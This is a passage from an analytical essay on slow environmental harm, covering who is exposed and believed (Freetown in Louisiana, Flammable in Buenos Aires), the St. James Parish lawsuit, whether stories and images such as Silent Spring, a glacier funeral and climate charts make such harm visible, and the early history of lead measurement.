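The economics were also unusually favorable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Manufacturers expected to develop substitutes, and having substitutes also made it easier for countries to phase out leaded petrol. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs, so the country had a reason to act even if others didn't. The treaty then gave other countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out,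 and it gave developing countries ten more years to comply.

Few of these conditions hold for carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, millions of businesses depend on them, and each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can act before a slow harm has killed many people, but it isn't evidence that they will when acting is expensive.

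Even this early action came after much of the damage. CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for decades, and a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would not recover until around 2066.

The people at risk also had more political influence than the victims of slow harm usually do. Skin cancer is most common among people with light skin. Many of them lived in the rich countries that made and used most of the CFCs, so the governments that had to pay for the change were protecting their own voters.

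## Who is hurt first, and who is believed?

Slow harm tends to fall first on people who live where land is cheap and officials expect few objections. Many of these residents can't afford to leave. Some notice the harm years before any scientist does, but noticing it early helps only if somebody with power believes them.

### Cheap land and few objections

A chemical plant needs a big site, and land usually costs least in poor districts. It also needs permits, which residents can delay for years if they can pay a lawyer, take time off work for hearings or call a politician they know. Davies (2019), in *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, writes that hazards therefore tend to follow the "path of least resistance" to communities with little money and few political connections. A company that only wants to avoid cost and delay will often build in a poor or Black community, even if it doesn't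 choose the place because of who lives there.

In Louisiana, the history of the land made it more likely that petrochemical companies would operate near Black communities. Sugar plantations once lined the lower Mississippi, and in the mid-twentieth century many of their owners sold them directly to petrochemical companies, which wanted the acreage and river frontage. Descendants of the people who had been enslaved there still lived nearby, often on land their families had bought after the Civil War.

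Once a polluting plant opens, leaving becomes more expensive for homeowners nearby. Suppose a family owns a house worth $100,000, and similar houses elsewhere cost about the same. If pollution cuts the value of their house to $40,000, they need another $60,000 to move, so the families with the best reason to leave may be the least able to move. Tenants can leave more easily, but low rents then attract other people who can't afford anything better.

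Poor people may live beside pollution because industry moved in near them or because they moved near it. Former slaves founded the Louisiana settlement of Freetown in 1872, long before the first chemical plant. In Villa Inflamable ("Flammable"), a shantytown beside a petrochemical complex on the edge of Buenos Aires, most residents arrived after the industry. Shell had been there for more than seventy years when Auyero and Swistun reported in *Expuestos y confundidos* (2007) that about 75 percent of the residents had arrived within the previous fifteen. Many came after the authorities cleared shantytowns in the capital.

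Whether the company or the community came first affects who is to blame, because a company can't have singled out a community that didn't exist yet. But the order makes little difference to a child who grows up there, and "they chose to move in" is a poor defense if the residents would otherwise have had no home.

### Slow observation in Freetown

Freetown lies on the west bank of the Mississippi, between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. An 85-mile stretch of the river there has 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries, and many residents and activists call it Cancer Alley. About 95 percent of the people in Freetown and the neighboring settlements are African American. Davies did ethnographic research there between 2016 and 2018, spending long periods with residents and interviewing them about their lives.

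One of them, whom he calls Daisy, had lived in Freetown for seven decades. She kept an 1878 deed in her bedside drawer, showing that her forefather owned the land, in case a lawsuit against the companies ever got anywhere. There were now 118 large storage tanks within two miles of her home. Her family used to grow vegetables in the garden, but the plants had changed over the years, and she said even the grass was less green. At times there was so much gas in the air that she could hardly breathe. She wasn't sure she wanted to move, because she didn't know where she would go and didn't expect the companies to pay her enough.

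Other residents described trees that slowly died and seeds that sprouted in the wrong season or not at all. They remembered birds and frogs they no longer saw. Some showed Davies cracks around their door frames, which they blamed on companies driving piles and burying pipes nearby. During the research, two people who had talked to him for hours learned they had cancer.

Davies calls this kind of knowledge "slow observation". Someone who has planted the same garden for forty years can tell that it used to produce more, but a visitor can't, and Davies often couldn't see the changes himself. The harm happens slowly, which hides it from outsiders but gives residents time to learn about it.

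Davies criticizes Nixon, who defined slow violence as "out of sight" and wanted scientists and writers to find "arresting stories" that would make people notice it. Davies asks to whom it is out of sight. In Freetown, people living with the pollution could see, smell and describe much of it, and they already had plenty of arresting stories. They told him that the companies and the state's environmental regulator frequently ignored their complaints. Davies concludes that the pollution continues because these stories "do not count".

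Nixon saw part of this himself, remarking that disputes about what counts as violence involve conflicts over "who bears the social authority of witness" (quoted in Cahill and Pain, *Representing Slow Violence and Resistance*, 2019). Cahill and Pain suggest that slow violence may be "hidden in plain sight" rather than invisible. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should tell the story. Nixon looks to writer-activists to tell it, while Davies worries that they will replace what residents know with something simpler and catchier.

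However, Davies's argument has a gap. A story can fail to count because officials don't believe it, or because they believe it and care more about something else. Davies cites an industry estimate that oil and gas employ about 16 percent of Louisiana's workers, and an official might accept everything Daisy said and still approve the next plant for the jobs. Better evidence could change the mind of an official who doubts her, but not of one who has already decided that the jobs matter more than her garden. Davies writes of a "politics of indifference" toward marginalized groups, which sounds more like the second official.

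### Prejudice and rules of evidence

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about who the speaker is. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where Tom Robinson, a Black man, truthfully denies having raped a white woman. The evidence supports him, but the white jurors won't take his word over hers.

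An honest mistake isn't testimonial injustice in this sense. If a regulator doubts a resident only because a faulty instrument shows clean air, the regulator is wrong but not prejudiced. British sub-postmasters, for instance, were disbelieved partly because the Post Office trusted its computer system more than it trusted them.

In her 1988 essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak argued that colonial rulers imposed their own ways of understanding the people they ruled, and that some of those people had no way to speak and be heard. When the British banned the burning of Hindu widows, they claimed to be rescuing the women, while Indian men who defended the custom claimed that the women wanted to die. Spivak found almost no record of what the widows thought. She called this kind of silencing "epistemic violence". Davies applies the term to experts and officials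 who dismiss what people know about pollution because those people didn't learn it by scientific methods.

A person's knowledge can be excluded without testimonial injustice. A regulator with no racial prejudice might accept only readings from an approved monitor. If there is no monitor near Freetown, Daisy's seventy years of observation can't get into the record. The regulator hasn't judged her less honest than anyone else, so this isn't testimonial injustice. But the rule still excludes what she knows, and it excludes people in unmonitored places most of all. Someone who dislikes wide uses of the word "violence", as Coady does, could accept this and simply call it a bad rule.

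Davies's evidence fits the broader idea better. To show testimonial injustice, he would need evidence of why officials ignored the complaints, ideally a comparison with how they treated similar complaints from white residents. His article relies on the residents' account of how officials responded. Some of them also said that companies had bought out white neighbors and left Black ones in place. If so, that is a serious inequality in who received help, but it doesn't show who was believed.

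He also interviewed only about 25 people, including activists, and met many of them through churches, community groups and environmental campaigners. People found this way are probably more worried about pollution than their neighbors, so we can't tell from the study how many people in Freetown saw things as Daisy did.

### Confusion in Flammable

In Flammable, the residents disagreed, and some were plainly wrong. About 5,000 people lived there, surrounded by a petrochemical complex, a polluted river, a hazardous waste incinerator and an unmonitored landfill. The neighborhood got its name after an oil tanker exploded nearby in 1984 and the companies built a separate dock for flammable products. The sociologist Javier Auyero interviewed officials, company staff and lawyers. Débora Swistun, an anthropologist who had lived in the neighborhood all her life, conducted most of the interviews with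 residents, some of whom had known her since she was born.

There was good evidence of contamination by then. A study funded by Japan's development agency had tested children aged 7 to 11 in Flammable and in a similarly poor neighborhood with less exposure to industry. Half of the children in Flammable had more lead in their blood than doctors then considered normal, compared with 17 percent in the other neighborhood. Lead damages the brain, and the children in Flammable also had lower IQ scores and more headaches, hyperactivity, skin problems and coughs.

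This is a strong case under the "doubling of risk" test that some courts use. High lead was about 2.9 times as common among children in Flammable as in the other neighborhood (50/17), so a child in Flammable who had it probably wouldn't have had it in the other neighborhood. But the comparison links the lead only to a neighborhood, not to a company, and the researchers couldn't establish where it came from. The air contained more lead than the law allowed, the canal was polluted with it, and companies had long dumped industrial waste in the area.

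Auyero and Swistun found that residents interpreted all this very differently. García, who was in his late seventies and had worked for Shell for 38 years, said that he and his wife had never been ill, so the air couldn't be very bad. They both thought lead was a problem for the poorer families in the newer part of the settlement, whose children, they said, were always dirty. Many other residents blamed careless mothers. But the study had found cases scattered across the neighborhood, not clustered in the newer part.

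Catalino, who had worked in construction, thought that the contamination was everywhere and that the companies had bribed politicians to ignore it. He was right that there was lead in the air, but he also believed some machines at the complex ran on atomic power. An official who wanted to ignore him could easily have cited that belief.

Felisa made appointments at the local health center and had helped organize the lead tests. She thought the neighborhood must be contaminated, but her daughter had tested clean, and she couldn't afford a test for herself. She and her husband also asked passing truck drivers to dump their waste outside the house so they could fill in their swampy yard, and they may have been adding to the poison without realizing it.

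In *The Social Production of Toxic Uncertainty* (2008), Auyero and Swistun attribute the residents' confusion partly to the "labor of confusion" by powerful outsiders. Officials ordered blood tests and then suspended them. Felisa said treatment for the children stopped when a new municipal administration took over, and the medical records were lost. Doctors told residents that their illnesses were the same as in any poor area, but told mothers of children with high lead levels to leave the neighborhood if they wanted the children to recover. Company representatives said the area was unfit to live in, and one Shell engineer blamed residents for smoking indoors and not washing their hands. Lawyers encouraged people to wait for a large settlement. The researchers don't claim that all of these outsiders meant to confuse anyone, but a single resident may have heard all of these messages.

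The other cause they identify is the "relational anchoring" of risk, meaning that people's views of a danger depend on their ties to others. Shell had employed local people for decades, and it is hard to think clearly about a danger when admitting it could mean losing the family's income. The company had also paid for school trips, football shirts, and a health center with seven doctors and an ambulance, which few poor neighborhoods had. One woman knew she had a high lead level but, according to her sister, wasn't getting treatment because her husband worked for Shell and might lose his job if the company found out.

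### When do residents know best?

Davies's account works best for changes that people can see, hear or smell. Residents of Freetown could notice a chemical odor in the bedroom without a laboratory. Davies acknowledges that the chemicals people can't perceive are often the deadliest. Neither a parent nor a child can feel lead in the blood at the levels that lower IQ, and most families in Flammable couldn't pay for a test. One couple who earned about 250 pesos a month said a test cost between 100 and 200.

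Slow observation also takes time. Daisy could compare her garden with how it was decades earlier, but most people in Flammable had arrived too recently to do so. They would have taken the smell and the dirty water as normal for the place, as the young fishers did their small catches. But a long memory isn't enough. García had lived in Flammable since 1950, longer than nearly anyone, and he was among the most certain that nothing was wrong.

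His job at Shell probably contributed to that, though working for a polluter doesn't always make people trust it. Some people near Freetown had worked in the plants or had relatives there, and one resident learned of a benzene leak from her daughter. Employment can give people information as well as a reason to ignore it. Which matters more may depend on how much else the company provides, and on whether anyone would lose a job for talking.

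Many places probably have some of both problems. The anthropologist Ahmann describes a divided industrial town where outsiders dismiss what residents know about their surroundings. The residents' knowledge is in fact partial, and they trade rumors and use what they do know to their advantage.

The remedy depends on which of the two accounts is right. If residents know what is happening and officials won't listen, the officials should change how they handle complaints. But if residents don't know, listening to them won't be enough and may even help the polluter, who can always quote someone like García. Free blood tests, with results kept on file when the mayor changes, would have done more for Flammable than a public hearing.

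Confusion also makes protest less likely. Perreault, a geographer who reviewed the researchers' book on Flammable, notes that they attribute the lack of collective action partly to the contamination's gradual pace. An oil spill happens on a particular day, but many people in Flammable had lived in the pollution for most of their lives and were still alive. Residents waited for more tests, for the government to relocate them or for a court to award compensation, all of which depended on other people.

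### Sincere but wrong about the cause

Even honest and observant residents can be mistaken about what is making them ill. One resident told Davies that "everyone round here knows someone with cancer". That may well be true, as it would be almost anywhere. Suppose 5 percent of adults in an ordinary town have had cancer. Someone who knows 50 adults there has a 92 percent chance of knowing at least one of them. If pollution raised the rate to 7 percent, a very large increase, the chance would rise to 97 percent. Hardly anyone could tell from their own acquaintances which of the two towns they lived in.

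Harm from the imaginary chemical plant described earlier would be even harder to detect. If the plant raised cases from 50 to 70 per 10,000 people, a resident who knew 100 neighbors would know of 0.7 cases on average instead of 0.5. One person could not detect that difference, however carefully they observed.

The same reasoning weakens García's claim, because personal experience is weak evidence for or against a cause. His good health at 77 shows only that the pollution doesn't kill everyone, and Swistun couldn't have interviewed any neighbors it had killed.

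Some of the physical signs are also ambiguous. Houses on soft river soil can crack for reasons unrelated to industry, and fruit trees die of age, disease and flooding. Memories of a better past call for some caution too, since people have reported moral decline for decades without good evidence of it. Auyero and Swistun heard many stories of a clean and healthy Flammable before the pollution. According to Perreault, they treated these stories as the standard by which residents judged the present, rather than as naive or as clear evidence of how the environment had changed.

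So it makes sense to judge the parts of a complaint separately. Daisy was well placed to know that her garden had changed and roughly when, but much less so to know which chemical, if any, had changed it. A regulator who believes the first claim and reserves judgment on the second does her no injustice, because the regulator is giving each claim the credence it deserves.

A resident's report that something has changed is a reason to test the air and soil, even while officials reserve judgment about the cause. If the resident's explanation is wrong, testing is more urgent, because the real cause could still be harming people. If officials use uncertainty about the cause as a reason not to test, residents can never meet the standard of proof.

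### St. James Parish in court

Officials can resist a complaint about harm without denying the harm, as a lawsuit in St. James Parish, the county that includes Freetown, shows. The community groups RISE St. James and Inclusive Louisiana sued the parish in 2023, along with Mount Triumph Baptist Church. They accuse officials of deliberately steering polluting plants into Black neighborhoods and want a halt to new plants. According to WBRZ's *Discrimination case toward St. James Parish residents heard in district court* (2026), the case went back to the lower courts after the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

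On January 28, 2026, a federal judge, Carl Barbier, heard the parish's request to dismiss the case. WWNO's *Federal judge to decide future of lawsuit to pause industrial development* (2026) reports that 28 of the parish's 32 petrochemical plants are in two council districts, both with Black majorities. Lawyers for the parish argued that the plants were built where the population was already declining, and that race had nothing to do with it. That could explain the location of the first plant, which dates from 1958, but it is less convincing for later ones, because people may have been leaving to get away from the existing plants.

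Much of the hearing was about intent. Barbier said a council member was unlikely to announce a plan to harm Black residents, and asked what else would count as proof. Danielle Borel, a lawyer for the parish, replied that she would have to "stretch her imagination". She thought a public official would need to have discussed race or someone's appearance as part of a proposal. Otherwise, she argued, the evidence could show only that one racial group suffered more than others, which isn't enough to prove a civil rights violation.

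The residents' lawyers said they had some evidence of intent. A 2014 version of the parish's land use plan created buffer zones around certain tourist plantations, schools and Catholic churches, so the parish evidently knew how to keep industry away from places it wanted to protect. Borel answered the wider complaint by saying that the parish "couldn't protect everyone, or there would be no industry". That sounds more like a decision about whom to protect first than like disbelief.

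Slow observation does little to counter this defense. A court could accept every story about dead trees and chemical smells and still find no proof of council members' motives over the decades when they approved the plants. A rule against unequal effects, known as disparate impact, would be easier for residents to use because they could point to a map instead of proving a motive.

Such rules exist under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. In 2016, an environmental law clinic at Tulane University cited Title VI when it objected to a methanol plant near Freetown, arguing that the plant would disproportionately affect African Americans. The plant got its permits anyway. In September 2026, a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain disparate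 impact requirements against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*).

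## Do stories and images make slow harm visible?

Writers, artists and campaigners have tried many ways to make slow harm vivid to people who don't live with it. Their success depends on whether the aim is to make people notice, care or act, since people can notice a harm without caring much about it, and can care without giving money, voting differently or changing a law. When Davies says the stories people tell in Freetown exist but don't count, he is mostly complaining that nobody acts on them.

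### A town that never existed

Carson opens *Silent Spring* with a short fable about an American town struck by a "strange blight". Hens sit on eggs that never hatch, apple trees bloom but no bees come, and children fall ill while playing and die within hours. In spring there is no birdsong. A white powder that fell a few weeks earlier still lies in the gutters. Carson writes that the people, not an enemy, had done this themselves.

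She then admits that the town doesn't exist. She knows of no community that has suffered all of these misfortunes, but says that each has happened somewhere. She makes the harm easier to see by putting poisonings that were scattered across the country over many years into one town within a few months.

This makes the fable easy to remember but a little misleading. Much of the book is about residues that accumulate for years in soil, water and fat, and a reader who expected a silent town could see a robin outside and conclude that everything was fine. In October 1962, the chemical company Monsanto used the same technique in *The Desolate Year*, a parody in which insects overrun a country that has given up pesticides. Both stories are vivid, so readers can't use vividness to judge which danger is real.

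Public attention and government action did follow Carson's book. In 1963, President Kennedy's science advisers recommended phasing out persistent pesticides, and in 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT. But the fable takes up only a couple of pages, and the rest is full of evidence. Carson was already a bestselling author, and The New Yorker printed much of the book in the summer of 1962, before it was published. Newspapers were reporting that summer that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, so Americans had a fresh reason to worry about chemicals that experts had called safe.

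### A narrator with a twisted spine

On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people within days. Many survivors have had damaged lungs and eyes ever since, and waste from the abandoned factory has contaminated nearby groundwater.

Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007), to which Nixon devotes a chapter, is set in a fictional version of Bhopal almost twenty years after the leak. The narrator was a newborn that night. When he was six, his spine began to bend, and he now walks on his hands and feet and calls himself Animal. A photograph of the leak could not have shown this injury, which came years later and will last for the rest of his life. Readers follow its effects for several hundred pages and also get to know a rude, funny and lovesick young man, so they are less likely to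 see him only as a victim.

Outsiders who tell such stories can take the place of the people the stories are about. Sinha raises this objection in the novel through Animal, who talks into a tape recorder that a foreign journalist has given him and accuses the journalist of having "come to suck our stories from us". The accusation is fair, but Sinha himself lived in Europe and wrote the novel in English, so including the objection shows that he understood the problem but does not solve it.

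Animal isn't a typical survivor either, since breathing trouble was far more common than a twisted spine. One character also can't show how many people were hurt. The novel's last line, "Tomorrow there will be more of us", refers to the larger number, but the book gives no figure.

The novel was shortlisted for the Man Booker Prize. Sinha had probably done more to help the survivors directly earlier, as an advertising copywriter, when he wrote newspaper appeals that helped pay for a free clinic in Bhopal. Appeals give readers something specific to do, whereas readers of a novel usually have to work that out themselves. In 2023, India's Supreme Court refused to increase the $470 million settlement that Union Carbide had agreed to pay in 1989.

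### Do people give more to one child than to millions?

Charities often put one child on a poster because they expect people to give more to a particular victim than to many anonymous ones. Psychologists call this tendency the identified-victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested it with real money in *Sympathy and callousness*.

In the first of four experiments, researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Save the Children. Some letters contained a photograph and short description of one little girl. Others contained statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about the girl donated $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics donated $1.17. The gap is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

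The researchers also asked how upset, touched and sympathetic people felt, and whether they felt morally responsible for helping. The answers did not differ significantly between the two letters. The girl's letter increased giving, which is a small action, but there is little direct evidence that people gave more because they cared more.

Adding statistics to the girl's story might correct the misleading impression of scale, but in another of the experiments it reduced donations. People gave $2.38 after reading about the girl alone, $1.43 after reading both her story and the statistics, and $1.14 after reading the statistics alone. Warning people about the effect reduced the average gift to the girl to $1.36 and left the gift to statistical victims almost unchanged. Small and colleagues suggest that the focus on single victims may be a "second best" arrangement, because the money might do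 more good elsewhere but people might give less in total without a single victim to focus on.

This defense depends on the effect being real, and later evidence for it is weak. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a correlation of only 0.05, which would mean that identifying the victim explained about 0.25 percent of the variation in people's responses. For *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (2014), Lesner and Rasmussen sent letters to 25,797 previous donors to a charity. The letter about one victim didn't bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about statistical victims.

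Maier and colleagues repeated the work by Small and colleagues and found essentially no effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication under *Sympathy and callousness*. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 3,671 participants, who chose how to divide money between themselves and a real child in need. In one experiment, some participants learned the child's name, age and nationality and saw a photograph. When participants knew exactly how their choice would affect the child, identified children received no more than unidentified ones.

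In other conditions, participants had to choose to find out how their decision would affect the child. People gave less to unidentified children when they could avoid knowing. This result may matter more for slow harm than the one about photographs, because people can usually easily avoid learning about slow harm, such as pollution in a river.

Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a working paper by the philanthropy researcher René Bekkers and colleagues also found that the identified-victim effect fails in field experiments. The working paper had not been peer-reviewed. A related technique called "unit asking" did hold up. Fundraisers first ask donors to think about helping one person, then ask about the whole group. This keeps the number of victims in view, avoiding one of the main drawbacks of telling a single story.

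Identifying a victim is also riskier when the harm is slow. A campaign against hunger can show a child who is certainly hungry. But if campaigners against the chemical plant put one of the 70 cancer patients on a poster, they may know only that there is at least a 29 percent chance that the plant harmed her. The company can reply that its chemicals might have had nothing to do with her illness, which shifts the argument from the 20 extra cancers to her case alone.

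### A funeral for a glacier

Campaigners can also stage an event. In August 2019, about a hundred people, including Iceland's prime minister, climbed a volcano in the west of the country to hold a funeral for the glacier Okjökull. A glacier has to be thick enough to move under its own weight, and the Icelandic glaciologist Oddur Sigurðsson had concluded in 2014 that Okjökull no longer was. The funeral was organized by Cymene Howe and Dominic Boyer, American anthropologists who had made a film about the glacier. They installed a plaque with a message to the future by the writer Andri Snær Magnason. In it, he predicts that all of Iceland's glaciers will follow within 200 years. He writes that people know what is happening and what they need to do, then tells future readers, "Only you know if we did it."

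The ice had melted over more than a century, so no particular day was right for a news story. The organizers chose a day and gave reporters mourners to photograph and a short speech to quote. Media around the world covered the ceremony. Harcup and O'Neill say public relations staff create events like this for the press, but this one drew attention to a slow harm.

A funeral also suggests that the loss is over, but most of Iceland's ice remains and is still melting. The plaque's message corrects this impression only for people who read it. The idea is also hard to repeat. Mourners held a similar ceremony for the Pizol glacier in Switzerland the following month, but Iceland alone has hundreds of glaciers, and reporters would be unlikely to keep attending funerals for them. The coverage shows that editors and presumably many readers noticed Okjökull, but it doesn't show that anyone cared more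 about the climate or acted differently afterwards.

### Stripes and a frozen lake

A single picture can also make a slow change visible by showing all of it at once. The British climate scientist Ed Hawkins designed the "warming stripes" in 2018. Each vertical stripe represents one year's average temperature, in blue if the year was cooler than a reference period and red if it was warmer. The picture has no numbers or labels. For most places it begins mainly blue and ends mainly red, so a viewer sees more than a century of warming in a second or two. Unlike the fisher with a five-year memory, the viewer can always compare recent years with the early ones.

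People have downloaded the stripes in large numbers and worn them on scarves and football shirts, so the design gets attention. We have better evidence about a different kind of climate picture. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, compared a graph of winter temperatures with a chart showing whether a lake had frozen each year.

They recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town known for its cold winters and ice skating. Half saw the temperature graph and half saw the lake chart, both covering 1939 to 2019. The researchers matched the charts so that the year predicted the temperature and whether the lake froze equally well. Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature graph. The published version, *Binary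 climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If we picked one person from each group at random, the person who saw the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61 percent of the time.

The lake chart might be more striking because it can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance that a lake freezes falls by one percentage point a year for 80 years, from 90 percent to 10 percent. The lake would freeze in about 16 of the first 20 winters and about four of the last 20. On a chart with a row for "froze" above a row for "did not freeze", most of the early dots would be in the top row and most of the later ones in the bottom row. Readers could easily see a sudden switch somewhere in the middle, even though the chance of freezing fell steadily.

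A second experiment, with 392 people after exclusions, supports this explanation. The underlying change was gradual in both the lake charts and the temperature graphs, but 73 percent of people who saw a lake chart said there was a point at which the pattern had clearly changed, compared with 56 percent of those who saw a temperature graph. People who reported such a point also rated climate impact higher.

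Liu and colleagues argue that even an ideal reasoner would be prone to this illusion. They built a statistical model that tries each year as a possible break, with one pattern before it and another after it, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each year is:

P(break in year *i*, given the data) ∝ P(data, given a break in year *i*) × P(break in year *i*)

The model tended to concentrate its probability on a few years with the yes-or-no lake data and to spread it more widely with the temperature data, because a gradual rise can pass for ordinary variation between winters. But the model assumes that one sudden break happened and estimates only its date, without allowing for a steady trend. The results therefore show that a break is easier to date in yes-or-no data, but not that an ideal reasoner would wrongly believe that one had happened.

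The higher ratings may also be partly sensible. A temperature graph doesn't show what two extra degrees would do to a town, while the lake chart shows one result, that people can no longer skate. The researchers tested something close to this with 200 people by relabeling the lake chart "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was clear. Another point against this explanation is that people who saw the lake chart thought the *temperature* had risen more, although their chart had no temperatures on it.

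The effect appeared again with data from five real lakes, where the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The researchers had chosen the lakes with the strongest trends, so charts of most lakes would look less striking. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once and spent only a couple of minutes on the task, whereas someone living beside a lake sees it freeze a little less often each decade.

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", because both charts represent the same amount of warming. That is a fair defense of the data, but if the lake chart works partly by making a gradual change look sudden, some people will misunderstand how the change happened. They may then expect the next change to be sudden too, and fail to notice it if it is gradual.

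NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy* reports that one of the researchers also suggested the experiments help explain the appeal of the warming stripes, which present continuous data "in a more binary format". This explanation is plausible but untested. The stripes have many shades of red and blue, and where the colors change depends on the reference period the designer chooses. The experiments measured how large an impact people perceived, which is close to measuring whether they noticed it, but not whether they became more worried about the climate or more willing to pay for cutting emissions. The researchers leave the study of action to future work.

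### Looking for graves

Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, uses maps, images and digital models to reconstruct what happened in a place. Its *Environmental Racism in Death Alley, Louisiana* (2021), on the petrochemical corridor that includes Freetown, began with a request from residents. According to Goldsmiths' *Exposing environmental racism*, people had discovered plantation graves on land owned by petrochemical companies, and RISE St. James, one of the groups now suing the parish, wanted help finding more.

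Many graves of enslaved people had disappeared from view. Researchers compared old maps and property surveys with aerial photographs and archaeological reports, and identified hundreds of places that might matter historically. The lower Mississippi had more than 500 sugar plantations when slavery ended in 1865, and more than 200 of them are now the sites of petrochemical facilities, according to Louisiana Bucket Brigade's *Forensic Architecture*.

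Louisiana law permanently protects cemeteries, according to Architect magazine. To use that protection, residents have to show that people are buried in a field, which is much easier than showing that a particular chemical caused a particular cancer. But the law may do little for people living nearby, since a company might be able to fence off the cemetery and build on the rest of the land.

The group also worked with collaborators at Imperial College London to simulate air flow and show how toxic pollutants spread across the area, Archisearch reports. *A Forensic Approach to Seeing Slow Violence in Death Alley* (Boyall, 2024) treats the investigation as a response to Nixon's claim that slow violence is short of images. A simulation can show a gas that no camera would record, but the picture is an estimate, and a company can dispute the assumptions behind it.

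Here residents and outside researchers each knew something the other didn't, whereas Davies worries that outsiders will replace what residents know. Descendants of the enslaved had preserved the knowledge of where their ancestors were buried for generations. The researchers found that a state agency listed around 200 properties in the corridor as ready for industrial development. Forensic Architecture says members of RISE hadn't realized that so much land was for sale. Residents could use a list like that before a company applied for a permit, when objecting is still relatively easy.

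The New York Times featured the investigation with a short documentary, according to Archinect's *Hidden Cartographies*, but the investigation's effect on decisions is harder to judge. Goldsmiths says the work gave communities "vital evidence" for their campaign, but the university is describing its own researchers' work. A map of graves or a simulation of polluted air would not answer the parish's argument in court that nobody has proved its officials intended to discriminate.

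### Would anyone have listened without a story?

Campaigners could accept that stories and images distort slow harm but reply that nobody would hear about it otherwise. If so, a modest distortion may be worthwhile.

People can learn from a message without characters or a plot. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) covers 10,527 people, some of whom read a plain statement that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The statement reduced misperceptions of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, slightly more than the difference between the lake chart and the temperature graph, but it only slightly increased people's own belief in climate change.

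The campaigners could still be right. People in an experiment see the message because a researcher shows it to them. Outside an experiment, the same message would appear among everything else on the page, and the campaigners claim that readers would overlook it.

Okjökull provides a better test, because we can compare the attention the same glacier got with and without a story. Oddur's finding in 2014 that the glacier was dead attracted little notice, while the funeral five years later made news around the world. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since 2019 was a peak year for climate coverage, but the funeral was probably the main reason reporters wrote about this glacier rather than another.

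*Silent Spring* offers a weaker comparison. A few months before it appeared, the political writer Murray Bookchin published *Our Synthetic Environment*, which also warned about pesticides but had no fable about a town whose birds had gone silent. Bookchin's book received little attention, but he used a pseudonym and covered many other subjects, from food additives to city life, so the lack of a fable may have been irrelevant.

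These cases suggest that a story helps when campaigners need the public's attention. It may matter less when officials already have a reason to listen to experts, as it apparently did in the American ban on CFC spray cans.

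## Does measurement make slow harm harder to ignore?

Measurement can reveal harm that nobody can see or smell, and it leaves a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But someone has to decide what to measure, where, and what to compare the results with. Leaded petrol shows how much those decisions matter, and how long a harm can continue after scientists have measured it.

### Typical lead and natural lead

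In 1922, companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The first injuries were sudden and easy to recognize. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes workers poisoned at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, in the 1920s. Eighty percent of them had convulsions, and five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed.

Slow poisoning from exhaust fumes was much harder to recognize. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably miss lead poisoning in a patient who had inhaled the metal, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

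For the next forty years, the leading authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe took a lot of measurements. He found lead in people who had never worked with it, including villagers in rural Mexico, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also believed that people excreted lead about as fast as they absorbed it, and that ordinary amounts were therefore harmless.

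His readings could have been accurate and still misleading. People had been contaminating the world with lead for centuries, so testing people alive at the time could show him only the typical level of lead, not the natural one. Young fishers make a similar mistake when they take a depleted sea as normal, but with lead, no one was old enough to remember a time before the contamination.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution while using lead to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory. In 1965 he estimated that the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues later measured lead in layers of Greenland snow and ice, the deepest of which dated from before heavy industry. The concentration had risen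 enormously since then, most steeply after 1940.

Patterson showed that typical lead levels were not natural, but not that they made anyone ill, since a level can be far above the natural one and still be harmless. Few laboratories could have checked his results at first, because equipment for measuring small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

### Baby teeth and catalytic converters

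Herbert Needleman, an American pediatrician and psychiatrist, looked for harm from lead in children who had never been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure, so he collected baby teeth, which store lead for years. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with a lot of lead in their teeth scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test than children with little. Their teachers, who didn't know the lead levels, also rated them as more distractible.

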